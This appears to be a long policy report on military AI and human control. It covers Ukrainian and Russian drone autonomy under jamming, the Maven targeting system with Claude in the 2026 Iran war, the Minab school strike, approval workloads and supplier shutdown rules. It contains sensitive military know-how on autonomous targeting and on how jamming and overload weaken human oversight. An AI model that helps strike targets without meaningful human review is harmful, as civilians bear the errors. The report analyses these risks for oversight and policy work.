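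Quick approval also leaves units with many kinds of equipment. In the first nine months of 2024, Ukraine approved 140 drone designs, or about one every two days. It now fields around 400 types. Pilots have to learn new models, and commanders need software to track them all.

Permission to use a weapon after this shortened process lasts only as long as the war, and officials expect every design to go through full adoption afterwards. With more than 200 designs waiting, Ukraine would have to abandon most of them or keep part of the wartime procedure.

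### How jamming breaks the command link

A jammer transmits powerful noise on the frequencies a drone uses for control or satellite navigation. Once the noise drowns out the control signal, an order to call off an attack can't reach the drone.

Russian forces use large jammers to cover wide areas and portable ones to protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment. The portable jammers cut the operator's link to the drone when the operator has the closest view of the target. A drone flying at 20 metres a second takes 15 seconds to cross the last 300 metres, and during that time the operator cannot correct a mistake or stop the attack.

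Vadym Sukharevskyi, as commander of Ukraine's drone force, said that Ukraine's own jammers frequently interfered with its drones. Hills and buildings also block radio signals. Some units lower the resolution of their video to avoid detection, according to Steckler. Their operators can still stop an attack while the link works, but the video may not show them a reason to.

Crews can sometimes fly a drone through the jamming. VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian targeting system, lets the pilot lock the drone's height, speed and direction when the signal weakens. The pilot takes control again once the drone is past the jamming, and then looks for a target. The drone therefore crosses the jammed area alone without having to select a target.

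### A cable or a locked target

Some drones are connected to their pilots by a thin fibre-optic cable, which unwinds as the drone flies and carries commands and video. The enemy has no radio link to jam, and the pilot can turn the drone away at the last moment if a civilian appears. Because the pilot controls the drone throughout the flight, this method needs no new rules about what a drone may do on its own.

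But the drone has to carry the cable and can't fly farther than the cable's length. It also needs a capable pilot for the whole flight, so using cable doesn't solve a shortage of pilots.

The alternative is terminal guidance, which Ukrainians call last-mile navigation. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the video and confirms it. In a demonstration for CSIS by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, the pilot then flipped one switch, and the software drew a red square around a moving lorry and steered the drone towards it. The company's module costs $50 to $100 and fits most common drones.

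A drone like this is semi-autonomous and can finish the attack after losing the link. Terminal guidance also helps when there is no jamming, because software on the drone avoids the delay in sending video and commands between drone and pilot. That delay can be two or three seconds, in which time a car at 60 kilometres an hour covers 33 to 50 metres.

The drawback of better recognition software is that more time can pass between the pilot's decision and the impact. Software that once recognised targets from 300 metres now does so from about a kilometre in combat and two kilometres in good conditions. At 20 metres a second, a pilot who uses the full range decides 50 or 100 seconds before impact instead of 15. With some systems, the pilot can still adjust the drone's path slightly if the link survives.

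For a commander who has both kinds of drone, cable-controlled drones seem better near civilians, where being able to call off a strike late matters most. Drones with terminal guidance seem better against fast vehicles or where skilled pilots are scarce.

### What "success" means in the CSIS estimate

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. The figures come from interviews with people from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies. Their agreement makes the figures more credible than a single vendor's claim, but some of the companies sell the software, and nobody appears to have run a controlled trial.

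"Success" means engaging the target, and Ukrainian forces accept a hit within a "reasonable radius". The drone will probably hit a tank or trench somewhere, though not necessarily at its weakest point, so a strike can count as a success even if the tank drives away. The figure also doesn't show whether the pilot picked the right target.

The size of the improvement depends on the pilot's skill. In the same CSIS study, operators said that most cheap first-person-view drones succeeded 10 to 15 per cent of the time, and that very skilled pilots reached 30 to 50 per cent. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College's online journal, reports a rise from 30–50 per cent to around 80. The two estimates are consistent if Kirichenko's starting point describes good pilots and CSIS's describes ordinary ones. In that case, the software roughly doubles an expert's success rate and multiplies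 an ordinary pilot's by five or more, so it partly replaces training.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, a crew needs an average of 1 ÷ p drones per hit. That is 8 drones at 12.5 per cent and 1.3 at 75 per cent. This matches what CSIS heard, that one or two drones now do a job that used to take eight or nine. But the 10,000 AI-assisted drones ordered in 2024 were only about half a per cent of that year's production. If the best units got them first, or saved them for easy targets, the results would look better than an ordinary brigade could expect.

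### The people behind one drone

A first-person-view drone needs a crew of three to six people to hit one target, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A pilot flies the drone, an operator watches the sensors and the jamming, an engineer prepares the explosive, and a commander decides whether to attack.

Better guidance can reduce the labor needed for each hit, even if every flight needs the same crew. If a crew of four needs eight flights to hit a target, each hit takes 32 person-flights. If the crew needs only 1.3 flights, each hit takes about five person-flights. For an army with fewer soldiers than its enemy, this may matter more than the price of the drones.

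A first-person-view pilot needs about three months of training to become minimally effective, while CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use a drone's autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a short lesson can teach a soldier to lock on to a target but can't provide much experience of finding targets, coping with jamming or recognising a false target. Hawley's warning about Patriot applies here too. If the software does the difficult flying, the army may send people to the front before they have seen the software fail.

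Long-range strikes need much more preparation. Ukraine's Lyutyi drone has hit Russian oil refineries, and one of its operators described attacking a target more than 1,250 kilometres away. He usually received a 15- to 20-page plan that covered the mission minute by minute. Such a drone can follow more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid air defences, and it has to cross a belt of jammers about 60 kilometres wide. When CSIS studied it, the final approach was still mainly manual. Ukraine shortened its approval process, but its most valuable strikes still require extensive staff work.

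Ukraine has a separate service for drones, the Unmanned Systems Forces, but ordinary units also fly their own, including the Khartia and Azov brigades of the National Guard. Ukraine therefore uses both of the approaches at issue in the American argument over a central command.

### Delta and the soldiers' map

Ukrainian units use Delta, a software system, to share what they know about the battlefield. It began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers in Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, who wanted to see what was in front of them. Developers added tools as soldiers needed them, including secure messaging, live drone video, ways to tell friend from foe, and coordination to keep drones out of one another's way.

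Delta's information comes from drones, satellites, microphones and civilians, who report what they see through a chatbot. Acoustic sensors can put an approaching drone on the map within about 12 seconds of detecting it. Officers and many ordinary soldiers see this information on a phone or tablet. Developers connected Delta to older equipment and NATO networks only after it was useful.

Delta's shared map lets a commander check, before approving a strike, whether friendly soldiers are near the target and whether another crew is already attacking it. This can improve the last decision the commander makes before jamming cuts the link, though Delta can't restore the link afterward.

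Delta also supplies most of the 5 million labelled battlefield images that Ukraine offers to its AI developers for training. The defence ministry says that software trained on these images finds 70 per cent of the enemy equipment visible in Delta's video streams, taking about 2.2 seconds for each item. This helps analysts, but by that measure the software still misses 30 per cent, so a commander who assumes an area is clear because the map shows no enemy equipment could make a serious mistake.

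### Russia's units and software

Russian drone crews are organised much like Ukrainian ones, with three to six people involved in a typical strike. Their software also developed from the front line upward. Russian drone units now regularly use Glaz/Groza, a set of tools that civilians helped create. Moscow is hurrying to build Svod, its closest equivalent to Delta, after Russian military theorists repeatedly named Delta as a Ukrainian advantage. According to CSIS, Russia has effectively shelved a top-down command network it had worked on for 20 years.

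Russia's example suggests that Delta's success doesn't depend on Ukraine's volunteers or its politics. Russia has a very different government, but it also ended up with software that grew from soldiers' needs, after two decades of trying the opposite approach.

Russia also has specialised drone units. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s New Deadly Rubicon Unit Escalates Drone War Against Ukrainian Civilians* describes the best known, Rubicon, and reports a July 2025 drone strike on a coal train that killed the driver and his assistant. UNITED24 Media is a Ukrainian outlet and not a neutral source, and the attack is better evidence of which targets Russian commanders permit than of how well they control their drones.

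Russia's long-range drone attacks mostly don't depend on a command link. In October 2025 Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones at Ukrainian cities, nearly 24 for every missile. The crew of a basic Shahed chooses the target before launch and makes no later decision that jamming could block, though jamming can still push the drone off course.

Much less is known about how Russia approves new drones. CSIS describes Russia's V2U attack drone as fully autonomous and says Russia is developing it without the ethical and regulatory limits that Western countries accept. That could allow Russia to field the drone sooner, but it also means that fewer people have to be satisfied that it attacks the right targets.

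### Has anyone fielded full autonomy?

Whether a drone counts as autonomous depends partly on the definition. CSIS calls a drone's autonomy "end-to-end" only if the drone is given a goal and then plans its own route, finds a target and chooses how to strike it. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon is easier to meet because it doesn't require a drone to plan its own route.

Several sources report that the drones are not yet autonomous. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, June 2025), written for the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, reached that conclusion about both armies. *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (УНН, September 2026) reported that AI still could not fully replace the operator. Ukraine's defence ministry says that a human makes the final decision on every target.

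Other reports describe drones that choose their own targets. Komersant's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets* covers an early Ukrainian test. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* and LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) describe two drones in Ukrainian service, the Hornet and the Bumblebee. Kramer's *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026), the most detailed report, describes a Russian drone called the Molniya.

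| Claim | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian drones chose targets near Bakhmut | A developer's account in June 2026 | Confirmation from anyone else |
| The Hornet can select a target by itself | An analyst at the Institute for the Study of War | He calls its guidance only partly AI |
| The Bumblebee can work without a pilot | Soldiers who use it | Whether a person first picks the target |
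| Ukraine tested full autonomy in Crimea | Fedorov, after he had left office as defence minister | Results and numbers |
| The Molniya chose its target in Zaporizhzhia | Wreckage, software and radio silence | Outside examination of the software |
| The V2U is fully autonomous | CSIS | Agreement within the same paper |

The Bakhmut claim is the weakest. The developer, Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, said in June 2026 that the tests took place about two years earlier, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. The main counteroffensive near Bakhmut was in 2023, closer to three years before he spoke. He may have rounded the date, but his account is a poor basis for dating the first killing by an autonomous weapon.

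CSIS is inconsistent about the V2U. CSIS first says that nobody has fielded end-to-end autonomy and that Russia has come closest, but a few pages later it says Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems". Both statements can be true only if "fully autonomous" means something less than end-to-end autonomy. For instance, the V2U could choose its own targets but need people to plan its route.

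The evidence is much better for the Molniya, a small Russian drone. On 6 July 2026, one flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and killed three people. Ukrainian officials say its crew had programmed it to fly to that station and choose its exact target there, most likely the propane tanks.

The drones carried cameras and small Nvidia computers but had no antennas for communicating with an operator. One flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). Reporters photographed the computers inside two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the computer model.

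A drone without an antenna has no remote pilot, but it might simply be flying to coordinates. Its software can show whether it selects its own targets. Ukrainian experts say they found terrain images for navigation and code that showed which kinds of object the drone would attack. They could read the code because the Russians had not encrypted it. So far, outsiders have only these experts' account of what the code does.

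Whether the drone was an autonomous weapon is also open to legal argument. A Russian lawyer could argue that a person had selected a specific group of targets if the drone would attack only the tanks at that one station. If it would attack any propane tank it recognised, the drone itself selected from a whole class of targets and was an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition. The list of target types in the code points to the second reading.

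It is less clear whether Russia has fielded the drone or is still only testing it, though a test with live explosives can endanger residents as much as an attack. Ukrainian officials describe tests that began in May. But three days before the fatal attack, a Ukrainian specialist known as "Flash" said that Russia was using autonomous Molniyas on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia, according to DSnews's *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони* (2026).

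Fedorov's statement about Crimea seems to conflict with the Ukrainian ministry's assurance that people make the final decision. Both can be accurate if the tests are an exception to normal practice. But without a legal definition of an autonomous weapon, Ukraine has little to stop the exception from becoming routine if the tests go well.

By late 2026, Russia had very probably used weapons in combat that choose their own targets, and Ukraine had at least tested some. Most drones on both sides still attacked targets a person had picked. The title of Radio Svoboda's *Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора* (October 2026) means "Found, hit. Already without an operator", but the summary quotes someone praising software that spots a target a kilometre away and marks it with a square. A person using that software could still decide whether to attack.

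### What a military at peace could copy

A Ukrainian unit usually finds out within days if a drone is faulty, because Russian forces jam it. An American brigade at peace might store the same drone for three years and discover the fault only in its first battle. If the Pentagon copied Ukraine's two-week approval, it would remove the tests without having daily fighting to expose faults instead.

In 2024, the American company Shield AI tested its V-BAT reconnaissance drone against seven powerful jammers on a Ukrainian range. Ukrainian forces flew it over enemy territory only after this test, and it found an air defence battery for a rocket strike. Any rich country could afford such a range as a substitute for testing at the front, but it would need permission to jam frequencies that civilians also use.

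Military requirements written without heavy jamming in mind also need revising. The American company Skydio built a drone to US military requirements written in the early 2010s, when American forces were fighting enemies who did little or no jamming. The drone used fixed frequencies, and Russian jamming defeated it. Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 while developing a better one.

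Temporary approval would also work in peacetime. A few units could get limited permission to use a new drone, and that permission would expire after, say, a year unless they reported that the drone works. Approval would end on a set date instead of at the end of the war, which would make it harder for the military to forget the tests it had postponed.

Whether it makes sense to let units buy their own equipment depends more on price. CSIS recommends giving American regional commands more money to spend, since they control only about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. This suits a $500 drone much better than an uncrewed fighter, because a unit can't try several fighters and throw away the bad ones. Ukraine also accepts less open competition in return for speed, which is harder to justify in a country that isn't fighting for survival.

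Some of Ukraine's methods depend on a front that moves slowly, which gives crews time to prepare positions within range of the enemy for cable-guided drones and to learn the ground they fly over. Early in the war, Ukrainian developers trained AI on video from roadside cameras, which worked while Russian columns drove along the main roads in the north. When those forces withdrew and the fighting moved elsewhere, the software became much less useful, and the developers had to start again with drone video. An army that expects to move quickly, or to fight across the Pacific, would have to plan from the start to retrain its AI as conditions change.

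Delta is probably the easiest part to copy in peacetime, because soldiers can use and criticise a map during any exercise. Volunteers and soldiers had already been working on Delta for about six years when Russia launched its full-scale invasion in 2022.

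## Human approval of AI-generated targets in the Iran war

The Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir, is software that helps military staffs find and choose targets. It does not fire weapons, and the Pentagon does not class it as an autonomous weapon because people decide which of its recommendations to act on. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, those people had to make thousands of these decisions, and a strike on the first day hit a girls' school.

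### From sensor data to a strike order

Maven uses two kinds of AI. Its original tool, computer vision, recognises objects in images. More recently, the Pentagon added large language models, the technology behind chatbots. An unnamed official quoted in Developments Today's *AI in the Kill Chain* said that staff give such a model a list of possible targets and ask it to rank them, taking into account the mission and the location of aircraft. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, the Air Force officer Patricia Brennan writes that Anthropic's model Claude provided this extra reasoning in Maven.

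A target typically passes through these steps:

| Step | What the software does | What people check |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Marks possible launchers, vehicles and buildings in images | Whether the object is what the software says |
| Combining sources | Puts images and other intelligence on one map | Whether the sources agree and how old they are |
| Building the target file | Stores coordinates and flags old information | Whether the file is still true |
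| Ranking | Sorts the list and recommends priorities | Whether the order makes sense |
| Approval | Displays the file | Whether the strike is lawful and worth its risks |
| Assessment | Collects images of the result | What the strike actually hit |

The time people have for these checks depends on the target. LatestLY reported that General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, said more than 4,000 of the targets struck in the main campaign were "dynamic", meaning they emerged during the fighting. A missile launcher that has just left its tunnel may be gone in ten minutes. The other 9,000 or so targets were mostly fixed or already known, so staffs could have examined many of them before the war. But an officer who approves such a target on the night of the strike relies on a label that an analyst may have given the building years earlier.

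### Targets struck and targets processed

American forces struck more than 13,000 targets, according to the *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) from US Central Command, which ran the campaign. The strikes took place over what Caine, quoted in the White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026), called 38 days of major combat. Central Command's earlier fact sheets, covering the first 13 and 29 days, show the pace of strikes falling.

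| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1 to 13 | About 6,000 | 460 |
| Days 14 to 29 | About 5,000 | 310 |
| Days 30 to 38 | About 2,000 | 220 |
| Whole campaign | More than 13,000 | 340 |

The first 24 hours had far more targets, over 1,000. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says this was ten times what was possible before Maven.

Steckler writes that computer vision raised Maven's capacity from fewer than 100 "targeting processes" a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. He attributes the figures to an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the government. They became public in a *WIRED* excerpt from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The Ukrainian site Hvylya, retelling the same excerpt, says that American forces went from "hitting" fewer than 100 targets a day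 to 5,000.

Hvylya's version can't be accurate for this war, because at 5,000 a day American forces would have hit 190,000 targets in 38 days, nearly 15 times the official total. Steckler's wording fits better, but it doesn't define "processing" a target. That might mean preparing a complete file for a commander's decision, or only having an analyst confirm an object that the software detected. These take very different amounts of human effort.

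### How many approvers the figures imply

The table uses the earlier formula for approvers (requests per hour × minutes of staff time ÷ 60) with these figures. It assumes that requests arrive evenly around the clock, that every processed target goes to an approver, and that one person checks each target. The checking times are invented.

| Targets per day | Per hour | Approvers on duty at 5 minutes each | At 30 minutes each |
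|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 340 (struck, campaign average) | 14 | 2 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 4 | 21 |
| 5,000 | 208 | 18 | 105 |

These numbers are minimums because they don't account for breaks, shifts or a rush of requests. Each target also needs more than one kind of check, because a lawyer and an intelligence analyst look for different mistakes. The assumption that every processed target reaches an approver is probably wrong, which would make the bottom row too high.

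Nobody outside the military knows how many people did the targeting work in the Iran war. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that some years earlier, the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had required 2,000 in 2003. If the work was the same, the human time behind each target fell by 99 per cent. Much of the lost time may have been clerical, such as copying coordinates from one system into another, and losing that does no harm. But the comparison doesn't separate clerical time from time spent thinking.

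Suppose a team of 20 worked in two shifts of ten, only checking targets. At 5,000 targets a day, each would get just under three minutes. At the campaign's average of about 340 strikes a day, each would get 42 minutes. Maven's capacity therefore did not force anyone to rush most strikes. A military that can process far more targets than it attacks could use the spare time for checking, at least for targets that aren't about to move.

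Commanders may prefer to use AI's speed for more strikes. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, says operators had "exceedingly small" windows in which to review targets. He also thinks leaders confused speed and scale with victory. O'Connor cites an Axios report that by July Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Iran was still fighting in November, and more targets per day would not have helped much with that.

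Speed also helped protect aircrews. Brennan reports that, according to a general, AI cut the time needed to send threat warnings to aircraft cockpits from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A crew can die if a warning arrives late, while a false alarm usually leads only to a detour, so there is little reason to make a person approve each warning. Strike recommendations are different because a strike on the wrong target can't be undone.

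### The school at Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood beside a Revolutionary Guards compound in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Video appears to show an American Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the area on 28 February, according to Reuters (2026).

Reports of the death toll differ. O'Connor gives 156 civilians, including 120 children. Reuters quotes Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva as saying 150 students died, while Iranian officials cited by The New York Times (2026) put the total at 175 or more. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, 182 people in all, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. Several of these figures come from the Iranian government, which has an interest in the number. Even the lowest figure makes this one of the deadliest American mistakes in decades.

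President Trump at first blamed Iran, then said he would accept the Pentagon's findings, as Hürriyet Daily News reported. Israel denied any part in the strike, and two Israeli officials said nobody had cross-checked the target with their forces, according to a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The best-supported explanation is old intelligence. People briefed on the military's preliminary inquiry told The New York Times that Central Command officers had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school building had once been part of the neighbouring base. An approver who saw a file labelled "naval base", with accurate coordinates for the building, could have spent an hour checking it and still missed the error without a recent picture. Adding approvers at the end of the process would have helped little if they all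 read the same file.

Another explanation is that people ignored warnings. Three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had passed over repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, even though the platform used to develop targets contained alerts, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Both explanations could be true, since the data could have been old and someone could have decided to go ahead even after the software flagged it.

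O'Connor also mentions reports of an over-reliance on AI. This is the hardest to assess, because the Pentagon has published no finding that AI selected the school or mislabelled it. If CNN's sources are right about the alerts, people failed to act on a machine's warning, which is nearly the opposite of automation bias. Staff could have done both by trusting a ranked list and dismissing the alerts attached to it. People also soon stop paying attention to alerts that appear on hundreds of files. The public evidence doesn't establish either over-reliance on AI or a failure to act on its alerts.

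Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). That is consistent with what is known, but most of the evidence is secret and Palantir has an interest in avoiding blame. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to a Next Web report that month. If that is true, a company can supply part of a targeting system and be unable to learn whether its product contributed to a disaster.

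Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated data shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the law of war requires. Feasibility depends partly on the workload. If analysts needed 30 minutes to compare each of the first day's 1,000 targets with a recent image, the checks would have taken 500 hours, or one ten-hour day for 50 analysts. They would have taken longer if satellites had to collect new images first. Even so, the United States chose when the war began, and planners could have left any unchecked building off the first day's list.

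The official inquiry into the Iran school strike has moved slowly. The Pentagon launched an independent investigation in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, and the investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April. An official told CNN that the later delay came from a need to investigate further, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. On 13 July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon publish the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had not published them by 26 November.

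The delay matters because, if the cause was a class of old records, the files on other buildings might have had the same fault, and Central Command needed to know that while it was still choosing targets. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies less in whether a human or a machine decides than in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". He said militaries don't get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

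Without such checks, nobody can calculate an error rate. If one target in 1,000 is wrong, a campaign of 13,000 strikes will include about 13 wrong ones. A staff that doubles its pace must halve its error rate to keep the number of mistakes per day the same. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation of the early use of military AI in Somalia for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm rose when American forces introduced AI to targeting there, and found no evidence that AI reduced harm. AI may not have caused the rise, since the pace of strikes and the rules for them can change at the same time. But a faster targeting process isn't enough evidence that AI makes bombing more careful.

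### Approving a strike or vetoing it

In March, Admiral Cooper said that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot". The Pentagon may since have changed what that means. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a blog post by the software company SoftwareSeni, cites a Bloomberg report of 25 June 2026 that the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. Commanders reportedly used to approve each engagement in advance, but under the new doctrine they supervise AI-generated targets, watch for civilians and veto strikes.

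The Pentagon has not released the text, and the public edition dates from 2018. A company blog's summary of a news report about an unpublished document is weak evidence of exactly what commanders must now do. The doctrine might allow supervision only in certain cases, such as defence against missiles, where Patriot and Aegis crews have worked that way for decades. Retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman, once deputy head of Army Futures Command, told Schogol of the military news site Task & Purpose that the United States is not using AI to replace humans, a statement also compatible with supervision.

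Whether commanders must approve each strike or can only veto it matters most when they are overloaded, because targets they haven't reviewed wait under the first rule and are struck under the second. At 5,000 targets a day, a new one arrives every 17 seconds. A single supervisor could not read the files in that time, let alone compare them with a recent photograph, so the machine would in effect decide most cases. At 340 a day, the interval is about four minutes, which is short but might be enough for simple targets.

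The reported change can't explain the Minab school strike, because the strike came at least a month before the doctrine was approved. Most of the 13,000 strikes also came before April.

### The networks around Maven

In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven a programme of record, meaning an established programme with its own planned funding. His memo said this would provide "stable funding and resourcing", according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Every combatant command was already using Maven before it had a permanent place in the budget, whereas Replicator had a deputy secretary's backing from the start and delivered little. Staffs could adopt Maven one desk at a time, without forming new units or finding storage space.

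Feinberg's decision also in effect made Maven the central system for Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's long-running effort to connect sensors and weapons across the services. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS think this demands a lot of Maven, which was designed to show intelligence and targets. A commander of drones also needs to see where friendly forces are, which aircraft are in which airspace and who is flying each one.

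The services have meanwhile kept building their own systems:

| Service | Its effort |
|---|---|
| Marine Corps | A service-wide Maven licence, through Project Dynamis |
| Navy | Project Overmatch |
| Air Force | Advanced Battle Management System |
| Army | A Maven contract, plus Next Generation Command and Control, begun in July 2025 |

The Army split its new programme between two teams, led by Lockheed Martin and Anduril. Drone makers add their own software, which usually controls only the drones they make. Army units told CSIS they were still struggling with ill-fitting versions of the map application soldiers carry on Android devices.

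Connecting six of these systems directly to one another takes 6 × 5 ÷ 2 = 15 connections, several of which need repair whenever one system changes. With a common interface, six connections are enough. In May 2026 the Army tried to move toward a common interface with Operation Jailbreak, a "Right to Integrate" sprint at Fort Carson, Colorado, where major contractors worked on exchanging data between their systems through open interfaces. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll had praised Ukraine's Delta for joining every drone, sensor and weapon in a single network. Bondar and Mande call the sprint a step in the right direction but "a patch on a fragmented architecture".

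A few weeks of engineering probably can't settle which service controls the data or pays for the interface. A single network could also spread errors. If a school is mislabeled in a shared database, every headquarters that consults it will see the same error, and their agreement may look like confirmation. The people who approve strikes need to know how old each item is and where it came from, but that information can easily be lost when data passes between two systems.

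### Whether targeting software is a weapon

Bondar and Mande want the Pentagon to treat software like this as a weapon once it can select and engage targets by itself. Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon by what it does, regardless of its physical form. Software can already combine intelligence, assign targets and determine what to strike and when, and Bondar and Mande expect it to do so soon without a person involved. They argue that if the software makes the lethal decision and the drone only carries it out, a rule that covers only the drone leaves out the software, which matters more.

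They add that NSPM-11, the president's June memorandum on military AI, requires AI systems themselves to be controllable. A directive that covers only the drone would exempt the software from the checks the memorandum is supposed to create.

The argument is strong for software that orders attacks on its own. Its implications for Maven are less clear because the paper describes its scope in two ways. The formal definition covers an agent that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator". Maven doesn't meet that definition as long as a person approves each strike, so the definition would have changed nothing at Minab. A few lines later, the paper extends the scope to any agent whose actions "can lead to a kill or to destruction". That covers Maven, but it might also cover a program that schedules tanker aircraft, since bombers can't reach their targets without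 fuel.

Just Security points out that definitions must be both precise and widely understood, and the broad version would not be precise. It could also overwhelm the reviewers. If Maven's developers made a substantial change every month and each senior review took six weeks, a year's changes would need 72 weeks of review. Officials would either delay useful repairs or approve them with little scrutiny, and such cursory approval would weaken the review of actual weapons.

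Supporters reasonably reply that human approval can become a formality without any change in the software if the number of targets grows or the staff shrinks. If commanders now only veto strikes, and an order passes from Maven to a weapon without another human step, the combined system might already meet the directive's existing definition. The Pentagon should at least have to state how many targets each approver may handle and request a new review before exceeding that number.

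Britain avoids much of the argument because its rules for military AI, including those on testing, apply whether or not a system is called a weapon. The Pentagon could similarly test targeting software with realistic data and tired staff, and keep senior review for systems that can attack without approval. That would address outdated records and ignored alerts more directly than relabeling the software would.

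Some members of Congress would rather extend the directive. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would have the Pentagon revise it to cover mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the magazine this would be a "big change". Mission planning is a wider category than targeting, so the Pentagon would still have to decide where the directive's coverage ends.

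### The supplier's part in the command link

The Pentagon's coercive action against Anthropic followed a dispute over contract limits on fully autonomous weapons. As described, those limits might not have stopped staff from using Claude to rank targets that people then approved. The limits would matter more if people supervised the system instead of approving its targets, because Anthropic and the Pentagon could disagree about whether such a system was a fully autonomous weapon.

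The Pentagon has a reasonable complaint about any supplier that can switch off its software during a battle. Such a company shares in human command without belonging to the chain of command, and soldiers can't plan around a decision its chief executive might make at any time. But a company that knows its model makes dangerous mistakes in a certain use has a good reason to forbid that use, and may understand the danger better than the military does.

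NSPM-11, a White House memorandum, supports the Pentagon's position. It orders national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. It is slightly unclear whether the exception for government approval covers only modifications or shutdowns as well, but the White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), applies it to all of these actions.

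The law firm Crowell & Moring emphasises the contract clauses that agencies must use to forbid suppliers from shutting systems down. A clause alone only makes a shutdown a breach of contract. To remove the supplier's ability to shut the system down, an agency would have to run its own copy of the model on computers the supplier can't reach, which the memorandum's phrase "or other means" seems to allow.

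The rule's effect on contract limits is harder to predict. A company that forbids autonomous attacks in its terms isn't disabling anything, but the government could say that the terms "prevent use". The same question arises if a company trains its model to refuse certain requests. An officer might mistake a refusal during an operation for a malfunction when the company intended it as a safeguard. The agency would have to test for refusals and resolve them with the supplier before fielding the model.

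The new rule could also delay repairs, because a supplier may not withdraw or alter a model until the government agrees. Suppose a supplier discovers that its latest model often confuses schools with barracks. Requiring approval is sensible if an officer with the authority to decide responds that day, but dangerous if the request sits in a contracting office for three weeks. A contract could name the officer who must respond and require the supplier to report serious faults at once.

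Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, including subcontractors. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year and must report each one to the president's advisers within 30 days. A dispute with the maker of one model could therefore disrupt a platform built by another company.

The memorandum's solution is to buy models from several suppliers. The government has said in a lawsuit that it also used Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, for strikes on Iran (Akram-Boshar, 2026, *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit*). A second model makes the military less dependent on any one company, but it makes different kinds of mistakes. Analysts who have learned when to distrust Claude's rankings would have to learn the same for Grok, and it would be better to do this before a war.

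## China's centralised command and autonomous weapons

The Chinese Communist Party controls the People's Liberation Army (PLA) directly and keeps most important military decisions near the top. This could lead the PLA to field autonomous weapons early, because a machine follows its orders and has no political ambitions. It could also delay them, because a weapon that chooses its own targets makes a decision that senior leaders prefer to make themselves.

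### Obedient machines or unwelcome delegation

The case for early adoption starts with the Party's doubts about its own officers. *China’s Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) analyses more than 9,000 AI-related purchase requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. It reports that the PLA sees AI that helps commanders make decisions as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) connects this to Xi Jinping's purges of senior generals. In Lim's account, Xi removes officers he distrusts and hopes that machines can make up for the loss, though Lim doubts that they can.

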